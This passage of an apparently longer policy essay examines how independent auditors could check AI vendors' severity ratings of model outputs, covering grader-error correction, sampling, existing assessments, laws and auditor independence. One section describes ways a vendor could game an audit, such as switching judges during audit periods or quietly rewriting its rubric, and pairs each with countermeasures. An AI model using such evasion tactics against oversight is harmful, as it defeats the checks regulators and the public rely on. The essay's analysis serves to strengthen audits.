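The auditor can correct for grader error if it knows the error rates. Let $c$ be the share of "high" outputs that graders catch and $f$ the share of other outputs that they wrongly flag. Then

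$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged rate} - f}{c - f} = \frac{0.0258 - 0.01}{0.80 - 0.01} = 0.02.$$

But the corrected rate is very sensitive to $f$. If the auditor believes $f$ is 0.5% when it is really 1%, the corrected rate is 2.6%. If the auditor believes it is 1.5%, the corrected rate is 1.4%. Either mistake moves the result by more than the half point the auditor was aiming for. Even measuring $f$ to within half a point, which is not precise enough, takes about 1,500 outputs known not to be "high".

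Reducing the errors is usually better. If three graders rate every output and the majority decides, they catch about 90% of the "high" outputs and wrongly flag only 0.03% of the others. They then flag 1.8% of all outputs, and fewer than 2% of those flags are mistakes. This assumes that graders make their mistakes independently, which is optimistic. On some software flaws, most of the evaluators in Wunder and colleagues' study made the same mistake about scope.

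### Why auditors should oversample flagged outputs

A random sample of 3,000 also contains only about 60 outputs that the vendor labeled "high". If 70% of them deserve the label, the auditor's estimate of that share has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Sixty outputs are far too few to estimate the share separately for each of four harm categories.

The auditor can instead draw more heavily from the outputs the vendor flagged. Suppose the vendor rated a million outputs and labeled 20,000 of them "high". The auditor draws 1,000 from that group and 2,000 from the rest, and the graders have the same error rates as before:

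| Vendor's label | Outputs drawn | Really high | Correct flags | Mistaken flags | Share of flags that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 700 | 560 | 3 | 0.5% |
| Lower | 2,000 | 10 | 8 | 20 | 71% |

With 1,000 outputs, the sampling margin for the vendor's "high" labels shrinks to about 3 points. Mistaken flags also become rare in this group, because most of its outputs really are "high". The mistakes are now concentrated among the lower-rated outputs, which have only 28 flags, so a panel can examine each one carefully. The panel should also check some of the unflagged outputs for severe cases the graders missed.

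To estimate the overall rate, the auditor has to weight each group by its real size:

$$0.02 \times 70\% + 0.98 \times 0.5\% \approx 1.9\%.$$

Simply counting the 710 "high" outputs among the 3,000 would give an absurd 24%.

The weighted result is very close to the vendor's claim of 2% because two kinds of error nearly cancel. About 6,000 of the vendor's 20,000 "high" labels are wrong, and the vendor missed about 4,900 severe outputs. An audit that checked only the overall rate would pass this vendor, so the auditor should report agreement for each level and harm category.

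An audit also needs enough outputs to estimate agreement for each combination of severity level and category. Four levels and four categories give 16 combinations, so sampling 200 outputs from each takes 3,200 in total. If agreement is around 80%, each estimate has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. For combinations with fewer than 200 outputs, the auditor could grade all of them.

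### What outside assessments cover today

Stelling and colleagues at the research organization SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies on 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many relied on words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. An auditor can't check whether a company stayed below a "severe" threshold if the company never defined "severe". The scores cover only written commitments, which the researchers caution may not match practice.

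For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies' practices as well as their policies on 37 indicators. They used public documents, benchmark results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Overall grades ranged from C+ for Anthropic to F for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Some indicators cover outside testing, including whether independent experts review a company's safety evaluations.

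These assessors' own grades are also hard to compare. The index grades safety frameworks under the same four headings that SaferAI used: risk identification, analysis and evaluation, treatment, and governance. Anthropic got a B- from the institute's panel and 34% from SaferAI. The two assessments may have covered different versions of Anthropic's framework, but different standards probably explain much of the gap. SaferAI compared companies with mature high-risk industries, while the panelists chose their own weights. SaferAI also published a quotation and its reasoning for each of its 780 scores, so readers can dispute them individually. The institute keeps individual panelists' grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how closely the panelists agreed.

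The industry has also considered how outside assessments should work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists an August 2025 technical report called "Third-Party Assessments", alongside reports on safety frameworks, capability tests and safeguards.

Neither SaferAI nor the Future of Life Institute re-rated outputs that a vendor had already rated for severity. No published audit of that kind appears to exist, although companies may have commissioned private ones. Hartmann and colleagues came closest when they tested five moderation services against human labels, but they used public datasets and yes-or-no labels. Public trackers grade models' outputs with their own rating systems, so they don't test the vendors' ratings either.

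### What laws require and what governments propose

The European Union already requires a similar audit. Under the Digital Services Act, very large online platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit at least once a year and give the auditor access to relevant data. They must also publish indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation, which gives auditors an error rate to examine. But these rules cover platforms' content moderation, which mostly involves deciding whether content breaks a rule, and they don't require a severity scale. They also don't generally cover the ratings a company gives its own model's outputs.

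The EU's AI Act covers the models themselves. Companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. The code also calls for qualified outside evaluators to test these models, with exceptions such as when a company can't find a suitable evaluator. They examine what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, but the code doesn't call for them to re-rate a sample of graded outputs.

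California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced ("frontier") AI models to publish their frameworks. A company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. This could encourage vague frameworks, because it is harder to show that a company broke a promise to act on "severe" risks than a promise tied to a number. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere.

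The current federal arrangement is voluntary. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six companies signed an accord in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) have agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Their standards for internal controls are not due until the end of January, so the auditors will be hired before the standards they might audit against are due. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) adds that the signatories still lack a full definition of the "critical areas" that the new controls must monitor.

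The US government also has a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, finalized in August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not released it. Outsiders need to see the framework's criteria to judge test results against them.

Three bills in Congress would create a stronger system. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

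| Bill | Who would test models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Companies need a license to release an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards |

All three bills would let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The bills mainly address whether a model is safe to deploy, not whether a company labels its outputs correctly. A regulator could still require an audit of those labels if companies used them as evidence of safety. Stiffler (2026), in *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*, reports that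 Senator Cantwell's separate plan calls for mandatory standards and continuous independent testing.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal that circulated in November, is the only one of these US plans built around a common scale. It calls for federal agencies to define AI hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires, as the Department of Energy does for nuclear facilities and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention does for pathogen laboratories. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners inside the companies would then check whether safeguards match each model's risk. The document names no author or issuing organization, so its political support is hard to judge.

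This scale would grade how dangerous a model is, not how harmful a particular output is. It would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. Examiners would stay out of content moderation, so the scale would not help align vendors' severity levels for harassment or self-harm. If an output audit for the hazards it does cover showed that a model at a low hazard level kept producing outputs at the top of the severity scale, examiners would have good reason to raise the model's hazard level.

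*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the gaps the committee found in AI safety policy. The first three concern things that an audit of severity ratings needs: definitions of harms and acceptable risks, legal powers to get access to models, and independent verification of safety claims.

The Frontier Model Forum also wants precise definitions in any law on incident reporting, because vague ones would make companies' reports hard to compare. The warning is sound, even though companies have an interest in narrow reporting duties.

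### When the vendor pays the auditor

A vendor that hires its own auditor can replace one that is too strict, and an auditor can please the vendor without falsifying anything. Suppose a sample of 3,000 outputs contains 60 that are clearly "high" and 30 on the border between "medium" and "high". A lenient auditor will report a high-severity rate of 2% and a strict one 3%, and both can defend their figures.

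In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and organization leaders signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have full control over what they write. In their view, AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and its pay should not depend on what it finds. The Digital Services Act similarly bans fees that depend on the result, and limits an auditor to ten consecutive years with the same company.

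These conditions are necessary, but they leave a vendor free to choose the most lenient of several qualified auditors. Vendors could instead pay for audits through a common fund, and an independent body would assign the auditors at random. A cheaper safeguard is to have a second auditor regrade a few hundred of the outputs, which would show whether the first consistently rated borderline cases lower. The AI Evaluator Forum also wants several organizations to evaluate each company and to be free to explain where their conclusions differ.

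Who sets an audit's scope matters as much as who pays for it. OpenAI has published four areas and seven principles for its outside assessors. A company knows its own systems well, so its suggestions are useful, but an auditor limited to them may miss the worst problems. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation will create meaningful oversight.

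Government examiners, as in the SAFE AI Act, would not depend on the vendor's money, but they might not be neutral, because officials can face political pressure to treat one company more strictly than another. In the dispute over Claude Fable 5, the government acted on a severity judgment that Anthropic and outsiders could not fully examine. Government examiners should therefore publish the same breakdown of agreement as private auditors.

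### Vendors that tune their ratings to the audit

Vendors could also adjust their rating systems to do well in audits without rating better in general. This is a serious problem for a fixed test set, but less so for an audit that samples past outputs, because the vendor rated them before anyone drew the sample. A vendor that expected that any of its outputs could be sampled would have to rate all of them well.

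A vendor could still game the audit by using an expensive, accurate LLM judge in the months it expects an audit and a cheap one for the rest of the year. The auditor can prevent this by choosing which period to audit after it has ended and checking which version of the judge rated each output. A vendor could also leave difficult outputs unrated, so the auditor should sample unrated outputs too. The easiest way to game the audit is to rewrite the rubric so that fewer outputs qualify as "high". The vendor would then pass by applying the new rubric perfectly. The auditor would detect the change only by comparing the rubric with older versions or with a reference set shared by several vendors.

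A vendor can legitimately learn from an audit. If it retrains its judge on the auditor's corrections and the judge then does better on a fresh random sample, its ratings have improved. Vendors should therefore have access to at least some of the corrected cases, and the auditor should never reuse those cases to measure performance.

### Whose judgment becomes the standard

A common severity scale could apply one culture's view of harm to everyone. If American companies wrote the scale and tested it on American raters, some of the differences between countries that Jiang and colleagues found would probably be counted as errors.

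This objection applies when an auditor compares vendors, because the comparison needs a shared standard, but not when the auditor checks a vendor against its own published rubric.

Separating description from judgment can reduce the problem. Raters in different countries can often agree on whether a message names a target, includes a threat, or gives working instructions, even if they disagree about how bad it is. If vendors published those answers along with the severity level, as FIRST requires for software flaws, a regulator or customer could apply different weights without rating the messages again. For harms that depend more on how people react, such as insults to a religion, the auditor could use panels from several countries and report each panel's levels separately.

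Defaults would still be influential because most customers would probably use a published level unchanged, as Resilient Cyber has seen with CVSS. So no single company should control the common scale, and the people who maintain the scale should include some from the countries where the products are sold. But companies' judgments already act as standards without a common scale. A customer in Egypt or Vietnam who accepts Microsoft's default filter relies on Microsoft's view of where "medium" begins, and has no audit to show how consistently Microsoft applies it.
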